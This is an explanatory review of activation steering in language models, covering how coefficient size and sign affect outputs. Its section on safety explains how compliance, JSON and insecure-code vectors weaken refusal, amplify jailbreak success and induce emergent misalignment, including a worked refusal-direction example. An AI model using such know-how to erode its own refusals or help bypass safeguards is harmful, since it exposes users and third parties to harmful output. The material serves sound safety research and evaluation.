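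The probability of the joyful word "happy" peaks at about 33%, near α = 2.2, and then falls because "ecstatic" replaces it. Most tokens follow this pattern. The slope of a token's probability with respect to α is p_α(z) × (M(z) − the average M), where the average is weighted by the current probabilities. Raising α moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average rises, and each token's probability starts to fall once the average passes its M. The average always lies between the lowest and highest M, so "ecstatic", which has the highest, rises throughout and "sad", which has the lowest, falls throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it, which leaves a range of α where the output is on topic but still varied.

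The last column follows an S-curve. The slope of F, the total probability of the target concept, is F × (1 − F) times the difference between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. F × (1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1, so F rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top.

A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M dies out in both directions, as "the" does in the table. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this in words as a return to the unsteered value, but their theorem and proof give a probability of zero.)

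Their third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. Lower cross-entropy means the model predicts text better. Near α = 0, steering raises cross-entropy by about ½ × α² × the variance of M, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the increase, whatever its sign. In the example, the increase is 0.03 at both α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, 0.13 at α = 1, and 0.11 at α = −1.

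The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", which follows for their idealised model. A real model isn't exactly at the minimum for every kind of text, so a small push could slightly improve its predictions on some kinds.

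### The limit of a very large coefficient

Real transformers have many layers after the point of steering, and they rescale their activations to a fixed length before each step of processing. This normalisation determines what happens when α becomes very large.

Suppose that the system adds αv to the activation h at some layer. Each later layer adds an update to the activation and passes the total on, so h + αv survives to the end. A layer computes its update from normalised activations, which have the same length however large α is, so the update can't grow without limit. If R(α) is the sum of all later updates, the final activation is

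h + αv + R(α).

The model normalises this sum once more before converting it into token scores. Normalising removes the overall length, so dividing the sum by |α| first doesn't change the result. That gives h/|α| ± v + R(α)/|α|, where the sign matches that of α. As |α| grows, the first and last terms shrink to zero and only ±v remains. The prompt affects the sum only through h and R(α), so in the limit the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

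For example, if an activation has length 10 and the steering vector v has length 1 and is at right angles to it, the cosine between the steered activation and v is α/√(100 + α²), ignoring later updates. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. At α = 10 the cosine is 0.71, and the original activation and the steering vector contribute equally. At α = 50 it is 0.98. At α = 200 it is 0.999, and the component from the original activation is only 5% of the length of the normalised result.

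The simplified model has no normalisation, so it describes transformers poorly at this extreme. Its output probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest M, and its cross-entropy keeps rising roughly in proportion to α. In a transformer, the probabilities approach a fixed distribution that may include several tokens, and the cross-entropy levels off. A plateau in cross-entropy as α grows can therefore mean that the prompt no longer affects the output, and it isn't evidence that the model tolerates large coefficients.

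### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They built the steering vector for each concept from 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that did not.

The predictions for individual tokens matched the results well at middle and late layers. Most of the plotted token probabilities rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. At α = 200, the ten most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Producing words about lying isn't the same as lying, so a very large coefficient may produce a topic's vocabulary without the behaviour the developer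 wanted. With steering at early layers, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept.

Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as the steering coefficient α moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at large |α|, as predicted. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell as steering towards evil increased.

The predicted S-curve was less reliable, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". They generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and another language model judged whether each answer contained the concept. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and difficult concepts such as lying gave less clean results than joy. In some cases the most likely token over part of the range was a full stop or a dash, so the output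 degenerated into punctuation and no longer contained the concept.

One departure was largely a measurement error. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose early, dipped, and rose again. The early rise came from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt with examples of near misses removed most of it.

The judge's standard also affects how to read the top of the S-curve. The original prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a list of joyful words would have counted as a success.

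Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied a stricter standard and found a different pattern. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and scored how well each answer expressed the behaviour, using a rubric written for that behaviour. The score rose to a peak at low or moderate coefficients and then declined. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly matters of formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. The models and vectors also differed, but the stricter standard probably explains much of the disagreement, because the probability of joyful words can keep rising after the text has stopped expressing joy in any useful sense.

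### Coherence and accuracy at high coefficients

A steered model can lose coherence abruptly. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with vectors from a version fine-tuned to write insecure code. They added a vector at each of the first sixteen layers and asked the model 313 questions. A second model scored each response for coherence from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 passed.

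| α | Coherent responses out of 313 | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

One of the failed responses at α = 3 began with four copies of the same formatting marker, and one at α = 5 began with nothing but markers. A developer who tested only α = 1 would have seen no sign of these failures.

The same coefficient did no such damage in another of their experiments. All 313 responses were coherent at α = 3 with a vector from a version fine-tuned on secure code, added at layers 22 to 25. The experiments used different vectors and different layers, so we can't tell which difference mattered. One plausible reason is that the first experiment added its vectors at sixteen layers and the second at only four. Each addition carries forward to later layers, so if every layer received the same vector v, the totals would be 48v and 12v.

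Text can stay readable but contain more wrong answers. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several internal features. They applied 14 such requests to two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions and compared the results with putting the request in the prompt.

| Model | Method | Requested behaviour (0–5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
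|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Steering produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but the gain was small next to the losses. The larger model lost less on both measures. The losses also varied greatly between requests. On the 8B model, steering towards conciseness left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards an educational style reduced it to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if its answer wasn't in the required format, so some of the loss may come from broken formatting rather than lost knowledge.

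The tool set the strength of each change automatically. Nobody had entered an extreme coefficient, so these results give little information about how accuracy falls as α grows. But they show that even an automatically set strength can be outside the range where the model works acceptably.

Anthropic's 2024 tests on Claude 3 Sonnet varied the steering coefficient from −5 to 5. That range applies to one older model and the particular features tested, so it isn't a safe default for other systems.

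### Why coefficients cannot be compared

The model receives only the product αv, so α = 10 with a vector of length 1 is the same intervention as α = 1 with a vector of length 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the dominant tokens at α = 200 with their original vectors, but at α = 2,000 after rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

How a vector is made also affects its length. Cao and colleagues used α = 9 with a vector from a model fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the data) and α = 3 with a vector from a model fine-tuned for three epochs. The longer training presumably changed the activations more and so produced a longer vector, although other training settings also differed. In parameter extrapolation, briefly trained models also tolerated much larger coefficients.

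A coefficient's effect depends just as much on the length of the model's own activations. With v of length 1 and α = 10, an activation of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.71, as above, but an activation of length 100 gives only 0.10. Activation lengths differ between models and between layers of the same model, so a coefficient that dominates the activations at one layer may have little effect at another.

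Dividing the length of αv by the typical length of the activations gives a fairer scale, but it still leaves out direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour curves as the steering vector moves in different directions. It tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Across these 36 combinations, the curvature in the most sensitive direction was between 50 and 3,727 times that in the least sensitive. Steering by the same length in two different directions can therefore have very different effects.

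The largest usable coefficient may differ even between two vectors for the same behaviour in the same layer. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples could be used at higher ones before quality collapsed. Using more examples probably averages out irrelevant differences between them, which a large coefficient would otherwise amplify.

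For these reasons, a validated range applies only to a specific vector, model and set of layers. An engineer who rebuilds the vector from better data has to measure the range again. A scale based on the change in the output might transfer better than α. KL divergence worked as such a scale for amplified models, but that result came from combining predictions, and none of these studies shows that it holds for steering.

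### Which effects reverse with the sign

People often expect −α to do the opposite of α. To see how far this holds, we can split any measured response f(α) into two parts:

odd part = (f(α) − f(−α))/2

even part = (f(α) + f(−α))/2 − f(0).

The odd and even parts add up to the total change from f(0). When the sign of α changes, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same.

For the corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues, the probability is 0.57 at α = 0, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. Positive steering therefore raises the probability by 0.26, while negative steering lowers it by only 0.12. The change has an odd part of 0.19, which reverses sign with α, and an even part of 0.07, which is the same for both signs.

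The fact that probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0 doesn't explain this asymmetry. Those limits can contribute when a model already chooses an answer 95% of the time, because the probability has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall, but 0.57 is near the middle. The asymmetry also remains if we convert the averages to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds rise by 1.30 at α = 1 and fall by 0.48 at α = −1.

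In the simplified model, the effect on preferences is an odd function of α. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes by α times the difference in their M values, so reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the change. The effect on cross-entropy is almost entirely even near zero, because it depends on α². Switching from α = 2 to α = −2 can therefore reverse the preference for joyful words, but text quality should suffer about as much at −2 as at 2. In the four-token example, "the" loses probability at both α = 3 and α = −3, although neither setting is meant to suppress it.

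In real models, curvature in the response is another source of even effects. For small α, a smooth response is approximately f(0) + aα + bα², where a is the slope and b reflects the curvature. The aα term is odd, so it changes sign with α, while the bα² term is even and does not. The bα² term grows relative to aα as α moves away from zero, so a vector with nearly opposite effects at +1 and −1 may not have opposite effects at +5 and −5.

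In the many models whose normalisation only rescales activations, steering becomes symmetric again at the far extremes. The final token scores for −v are exactly the negatives of those for v, so the most likely tokens at a huge negative coefficient are the least likely ones at a huge positive coefficient. This symmetry isn't very useful, because those tokens may not express the opposite concept or share any theme. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered several models to α = −200, none of the dominant tokens they plotted was related to the steered concept.

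### Why the negative end depends on the contrast prompts

A steering vector's name usually describes only the positive examples, but subtracting the vector moves the model towards the negative ones.

Developers usually choose negative examples that either express the opposite of the concept or form a varied sample that merely lacks it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate the choice with a vector for lowercase letters. The positive contexts contain only lowercase letters, while the negative contexts could be all uppercase, or half uppercase and half Greek.

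In their model, M(z) for a token outside the target concept is −s × log(a/b). Here s is the share of negative contexts that belong to the token's own concept, and a/b is how many times more likely the token is after its own concept than after another. Suppose a/b is 20 for every token. These are the M values for each choice of negative contexts, and the probabilities at α = −2 after a lowercase context:

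| Tokens | M, uppercase negatives | Probability | M, mixed negatives | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 3.0 | 0.01% | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| Uppercase | −3.0 | 99.7% | −1.5 | 49.9% |
| Greek | 0 | 0.2% | −1.5 | 49.9% |

Both vectors push towards lowercase letters when the steering coefficient α is positive, so a test at positive values might not distinguish them. At α = −2, one gives uppercase letters almost every time, while the other is as likely to give Greek letters as uppercase ones.

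The same ambiguity affects real behaviours. If the negative examples for joy are sad texts, a negative coefficient should make the model's output sadder. If they are ordinary texts, it should push the output towards whatever distinguishes ordinary text from joyful text, which might be a neutral tone, longer sentences or a change of subject. Bas and Novak, who followed a method from the 2025 work on persona vectors, asked for negative examples with "opposite or neutral behavior". That is reasonable for positive steering, which is all they tested, but someone who later used a coefficient of −5 would need to know which kind of negative example each vector used.

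A developer who wants the negative end of a steering vector to be meaningful should therefore choose the negative examples as carefully as the positive ones. If the aim is only to remove a behaviour, neutral examples are probably better than opposite ones, because overshooting then moves the output towards ordinary text at first. At a large enough coefficient, normalisation still makes the output independent of the prompt.

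### Measurements of reversed signs

Models vary in how symmetrically they respond to positive and negative steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a nearly complete reversal. Vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed how often attempts to bypass the model's safeguards succeeded. At a coefficient of −1.5, vectors that had raised the success rate under positive steering lowered it, and vice versa. However, some curves over the whole range of coefficients had sharp or asymmetric swings, particularly in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

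In a small protein model, whether negative steering reversed the effect of positive steering depended on the property. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying selected neurons by negative numbers, rather than adding a vector. Negative steering completely reversed the effect on a score of how strongly a protein repels water, but had no clear direction for a measure of instability. For molecular weight, one set of neurons was labelled for high weight and another for low. Negative steering should have lowered the weight with the first set and raised it with the second, but it raised the weight with both. A large even part, meaning a component of the effect that is the same for either sign, would produce this result, although a wrong label on one set of neurons could also explain it.

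Bas and Novak cite Miehling and colleagues (2025), who found that models are often easier to steer in one direction than in the other along the same dimension. Coefficients of equal size and opposite sign may therefore have very unequal effects. Testing the positive half of a range gives some idea of the damage to expect at small negative coefficients, but it can't replace testing the negative half.

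### Inputs and vectors that move the wrong way

Sometimes even a positive coefficient reduces the behaviour it should increase. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a vector could have the intended effect on most inputs and the opposite effect on others. Later papers give different figures for how common this was. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, give the share of reversed inputs as between 3% and 50%, depending on the model, dataset and layer, while Azizi and colleagues give it as 30–50%.

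An average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If steering raises a probability by 0.2 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on 30, the average change is +0.08, and the vector appears to work weakly. Reversing the sign would raise the probability on the 30 inputs but lower it on the 70, so no single coefficient works for both groups. A larger coefficient increases the error on the 30 along with the benefit to the 70.

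Tan and colleagues attributed the reversals to accidental patterns in the examples. For instance, if the positive examples in a multiple-choice dataset had A as their answer more often than B, the vector would partly push towards the letter A. This would make the desired answer more likely when it was A and less likely when it was B.

Another explanation is that no single direction represents the behaviour well. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If they point in different directions, the average may represent none of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that how closely the differences agreed in direction correlated with every measure of steering success in the study.

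The size of the difference is much less informative. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. The two findings are compatible because a few large differences in inconsistent directions can still produce a long average vector. Before steering, a developer can check with little effort whether the differences agree in direction, and this agreement seems a better warning sign than the vector's length.

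Torop and colleagues found a different failure, in which a vector has the wrong effect on average, not just on a minority of inputs. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they built a vector from texts with and without a concept, such as corrigibility or myopia (favouring short-term rewards). They then checked how well the vector separated the two kinds of text and how the concept's presence in the output changed as α varied.

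Some vectors detected the concept very well but suppressed it when added and promoted it when subtracted. This occurred in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, with examples across five concepts. Adding αv always makes the head's output look more like its output on text that contains the concept, because it moves that output along v. But the rest of the network determines how this change affects the text the model generates, and a direction that correlates with a concept doesn't necessarily cause the model to express it.

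These inverted vectors moved the activations of later heads towards the absence of the concept, whereas ordinary vectors moved them towards its presence. Torop and colleagues present this as a sign of inversion, not as an explanation of it. They used it to decide which vectors to flip, without generating or scoring any text. Flipping those vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

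Inverted vectors are easier to correct than reversed inputs, because changing the vector's sign fixes it for most inputs. But since some vectors are inverted, software can't infer the direction of an effect from the sign of α. If a vector is inverted, a rule that permits only positive coefficients would permit only the direction the developer wanted to exclude.

Azizi and colleagues claim that, for three of their four behaviours, the standard vector has the wrong sign at most layers. They attribute this to a component that makes up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length but lies along the directions to which behaviour is most sensitive. When they steered with this component alone, they counted between 53% and 100% of inputs as moving the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer.

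Those percentages don't establish a reversal, because the researchers looked only at probabilities after steering. They counted an input as moving the wrong way if a token that signals the opposite of the desired behaviour was then more probable than one that signals the desired behaviour. Suppose steering raises the probability of the desired token from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of the opposite token from 0.6 to 0.5. Steering has helped, but the input still counts as moving the wrong way.

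Their proposed repair has better support. Removing the sensitive component barely changes the vector, whose cosine similarity to the original stays above 0.97, and the cleaned vector outperformed the standard one in all 25 open-ended writing conditions tested. They also report that the sensitive directions disrupted control with either sign, which suggests that much of the effect of these directions is the same at α and −α. If so, removing them should make positive and negative steering more symmetric, but testing that would require measuring the same inputs at α, at −α and without steering.

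## Can a steering coefficient weaken safety behaviour it was not meant to change?

Yes, and it can happen at moderate coefficients, while the text is still fluent. Researchers have steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to answer in JSON, and found that the models also complied with harmful requests more often. Keeping the coefficient α low enough for readable text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

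### Harm at moderate coefficients

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, considered a developer who only wants a more useful product and whose users can't change the steering. They tested three older open models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

They did not use an extreme coefficient for either vector. To find the first, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and with the opening of a helpful answer, and took the direction that separates the two. They used a coefficient of about 1.3, at which Llama 3 answered ordinary questions about as well as it did without steering. They derived the second vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. A formula set its coefficient at each token, adding just enough to bring the activation along the vector to its average for prompts that ask for JSON.

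Both vectors had the intended effect. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests, and a language model trained for the purpose judged the answers. Compliance steering raised Llama 3's share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. Under compliance steering, all three models also improved on a quality measure based on GPT-4.

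Steering also made jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, more successful. One automated attack, which keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, succeeded in 77% of cases against unsteered Llama 2, 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering.

The compliance result is less surprising because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The researchers also seem to have chosen 1.3 partly because the model refused few *harmful* questions at that value, which a careful developer would have treated as a warning. The JSON vector is a better test of an unintended effect.

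*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested nine vectors, for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. Six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. Incomprehensible answers were rare.

Without an attack, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Averaged over all behaviours and coefficients, the change was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. The effects were much larger when the researchers put the requests into simple attack templates: steering then raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. In Qwen 14B, the average change was 3.3 points without an attack and 20.6 with one of the templates. (The paper's opening illustration has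 steering alone raising this model's harmful answers from 4% to 42%, which fits poorly with those averages.)

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports a similar gap. After steering to reduce excessive refusals, the model still refused direct harmful requests, but jailbreaks succeeded substantially more often. A coefficient can therefore pass a test that uses only direct requests and still make the model easier to attack.

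### Overlap with the refusal direction

One explanation is geometric. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Researchers find it by the usual method of contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

Let c be the cosine between a steering vector v and this refusal direction. Adding αv then moves the activation along the refusal direction by

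c × α × ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If c is negative, a positive α weakens refusal and a negative α strengthens it. If c is positive, the effects are the other way round.

Suppose that ‖v‖ = 10 and c = −0.2, and that the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 4. A coefficient of 1.5 lowers the component by 3, and a coefficient of −1.5 raises it by 3:

| Request | α = 0 | α = 1.5 | α = −1.5 |
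|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful | 6, refuses | 3, complies | 9, refuses |
| Clearly harmful | 8, refuses | 5, refuses | 11, refuses |
| Clearly harmful, with an attack that lowers the component by 3 | 5, refuses | 2, complies | 8, refuses |
| Harmless | 2, answers | −1, answers | 5, refuses |

In the third row, neither the attack nor the steering makes the model comply on its own, but the two together do. This would explain why steering that looks almost harmless on direct requests can make attacks much more effective. In the last row, steering with the opposite sign makes the model refuse a harmless request.

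A limit on α doesn't limit the shift unless c and ‖v‖ are also known. Lowering the component by 3 takes a coefficient of 15 when c = −0.02, but only 0.5 when c = −0.6.

The measurements in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* fit this account well. For each model, the researchers compared the nine vectors' cosines with how fast the share of harmful answers rose with α. Under one attack template, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The sixth and smallest model showed no correlation under that template but did in the other tests.

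A behaviour's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards that behaviour would affect safety. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly along the refusal direction, so steering with this vector made jailbreaks less successful. It also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A vector for a model's self-awareness had the opposite effects.

The relationship was steepest in the largest model. In Qwen 32B, a cosine 0.1 lower was associated with about 19 more percentage points of attack success per unit of α, compared with about 4 in Llama 2 7B. The paper concludes that larger models are more sensitive. But the cosine doesn't measure the vector's length, so longer vectors could explain part of the difference.

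The explanation got weaker support from a direct test, in which the researchers removed the refusal component from each vector, making c zero. The average effect of steering on safety fell by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, though it should have disappeared if overlap with this one direction were the whole cause. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may restore the component they removed. The cosine may also partly stand in for some other property of the vectors that matters more.

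Random vectors are another reason to doubt that overlap explains everything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that even steering in a random direction can make a model comply with harmful requests. The conference version reports that compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, with any given direction, so it should hardly move the refusal component unless it is very long.

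### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues propose a second explanation, which builds on a 2024 hypothesis that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins with "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" will most likely go on to give the help the user asked for.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 98% of its responses to harmful requests, and steering lowers this to 60%. If the opening nearly always determines whether the model complies, harmful answers rise from about 2% to about 40%, even if steering has no effect on any later token. This could also explain why a formatting vector can weaken refusals. A model that starts its answer with the opening bracket of a JSON object has already passed the point where it would normally apologise and decline.

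To test this, the researchers collected 125 harmful answers from another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The KL divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. KL divergence doesn't show which way the predictions changed, so the claim that steering favours compliant openings rests partly on the sample answers in the paper.

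The two explanations are compatible, because a smaller refusal component would make the model less likely to open with a refusal. Xiong and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones. This is weak evidence because such plots distort distances, and the researchers describe theirs as only illustrative.

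### Misalignment from a narrow vector

The insecure-code vectors that Cao and colleagues tested for coherence also made the original model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, such as disinformation and illegal goods. They counted an answer only if GPT-4o-mini judged it both harmful and coherent. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the same test, whose 313 questions were all harmful requests:

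| α | Harmful and coherent answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The harmful share fell after 2.5 because the text was breaking down, as the previous section described, not because the model had become safe again. Of the 63 answers that were still coherent at α = 3, 40 were harmful. A developer who looked only at the harmful share could conclude that 5 is a safer setting than 2.5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) criticises safety evaluations of steering because they often report harmfulness and refusal rates without checking whether the text makes sense.

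In their main tests, Cao and colleagues steered six models at fewer layers, with α = 3. Coherent harmful answers rose from under 5% to between 11% and 62%, depending on the model and the set of requests. In every case, the steered model gave more of them than the model fine-tuned on insecure code. This seems less surprising because α = 3 adds three times the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused, so at those layers it extrapolates past the fine-tuned model. The exact percentages are uncertain, because apparently identical settings gave 23% in one test and 34% in another.

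An ordinary steering vector doesn't necessarily weaken safety behaviour. Cao and colleagues' vector from the model fine-tuned on *secure* code, applied with the same coefficient and layers, produced no harmful answers to 613 requests. All but one of the answers were coherent, so broken text doesn't explain the result.

Their tests also consist of openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure how much steering weakens refusal. Misalignment usually means something broader, such as giving harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* comes closer to testing for this broader misalignment. It reports that a vector fitted to a single example made harmful output more likely on unrelated, open-ended questions.

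### Steering that keeps or improves safety

The side effect is at least partly avoidable. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. With the new vector, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 5% of direct requests, compared with 36% for the old vector in the same test and 4% without steering. Under attack, the rate was 76% with the new vector, 93% with the old one and 73% without steering. The model still refused only 1% of harmless requests, so the change barely reduced its usefulness. Xiong and colleagues tested the new vector on only one model and call the study preliminary.

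Other researchers steer models towards refusal on purpose and try to avoid making them refuse harmless requests as well. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) raises the steering strength from 0 to 1 in four models that accept images. The models began to refuse an unsafe request at around 0.4 and a safe one at around 0.6, so steering between those strengths stopped only the unsafe request. This demonstration used one request of each kind, and the range could be narrower or absent for others.

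A fixed coefficient may be unsuitable for this task. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that vary the steering with the request, such as by applying it only when the model's activations suggest harm. One of them, *AlphaSteer* (2025), learns steering that leaves the activations for harmless prompts unaffected.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) calculates the coefficient from the activations. It measures the distance from the current activation to the average for accepted requests and to the average for refused ones, and limits the step to the shorter distance. During generation, it steers only the first token because that token largely determines the rest of the answer. The explanation for accidental harm relies on this same property of language models.

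The effect of these methods still depends on the coefficient's sign. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) compares steering methods across seven areas, including refusal, bias and hallucination, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. How well steering worked depended on the combination of method, model and area, and every method tested had substantial side effects.

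### Doubts about automated judges

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of harm or refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* instructed its judge to count misleading answers as jailbroken even if they were harmless. One of the nine vectors steered towards hallucination, so it could have raised the jailbreak score without weakening refusal.

Xiong and colleagues used two different judges to measure how often models refused harmful requests from another benchmark, and the results show how much the choice matters:

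| Model | First judge, before and after compliance steering | Second judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85%, 79% | 90%, 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25%, 11% | 86%, 30% |
| Gemma 7B | 85%, 53% | 90%, 68% |

The two judges' scores for the unsteered Llama 3 differ by 61 points, so at least one judge must be badly wrong. The estimated effect of steering is 14 points with one judge and 56 with the other. Refusals fell in all three models according to both judges, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

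The evidence is weaker for JSON steering. Refusals fell by 2 to 15 points according to the first judge, but by only 3 to 5 points according to the second. The rise in Llama 2's harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% also suggests weaker refusal, so a formatting vector probably weakens refusal somewhat, but much less than a vector built to reduce refusals.

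## Should a system clip an out-of-range input or reject it?

An interface that receives preference weights from other programs should usually reject an out-of-range vector and return an error. Clipping keeps the service running, but it changes the request, possibly to one that gives safety no weight. Clipping is easier to defend when the user can see it happen, as with a slider that stops at its end, or when someone has tested the system at the limit and found its behaviour acceptable.

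### Several operations called clipping

Clipping a single number moves it to the nearest limit, so if a steering coefficient may run from −10 to 10, 50 becomes 10. How to clip a weight vector is less obvious, because its weights must also sum to one and programmers can restore that total in several ways.

One program might limit each entry to between 0 and 1, then divide by the total. Another might set only the negative entries to zero before dividing. A third might find the nearest point in the preference simplex by subtracting the same amount from every entry and replacing negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the total is one. For (1.4, 0.2, −0.6), the amount is 0.4, which leaves (1, 0, 0).

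| Input | Limit each entry to [0, 1], then divide | Zero the negatives, then divide | Nearest point in the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2, −0.6) | (0.83, 0.17, 0) | (0.875, 0.125, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (70, 30) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) |
| (−0.2, −0.3) | division by zero | division by zero | (0.55, 0.45) |
| (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For the percentages in the second row, only one method recovers what the caller probably meant. Another gives the two objectives equal weight, and taking the nearest point drops the second objective altogether.

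A softmax, which raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total, always gives positive weights that sum to one. But it also changes valid weights, turning (0.7, 0.3) into about (0.60, 0.40). Documentation that mentions only "clipping" out-of-range weights therefore doesn't specify the resulting weights, and two servers running the same model could compute different weights from the same request.

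### What silent clipping hides

With the weights in the order (helpful, harmless), all three methods turn (2, −1) into (1, 0). In the earlier example about replacing a roof tile, this lowers the probability of the unsafe answer from 63% to 30%, which is still above the reference policy's 25%.

A sign bug has a more troubling result. Suppose a cautious developer wants (0.2, 0.8), but the bug sends (0.2, −0.8). Every method in the table turns this into (1, 0). The developer wanted a system that gives the unsafe answer 9% of the time but gets one that gives it 30% of the time, and sees no error. If the logs record only the clipped weights, the request looks like an ordinary one for full helpfulness.

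Clipping also removes the difference between a small excess and an extreme one, since (1.05, −0.05) and (5, −4) both become (1, 0). A researcher who raises the helpfulness weight from 1 to 5 and lowers the other from 0 to −4 would see no change in behaviour, and might conclude that the model tolerates extreme weights even though it never received them.

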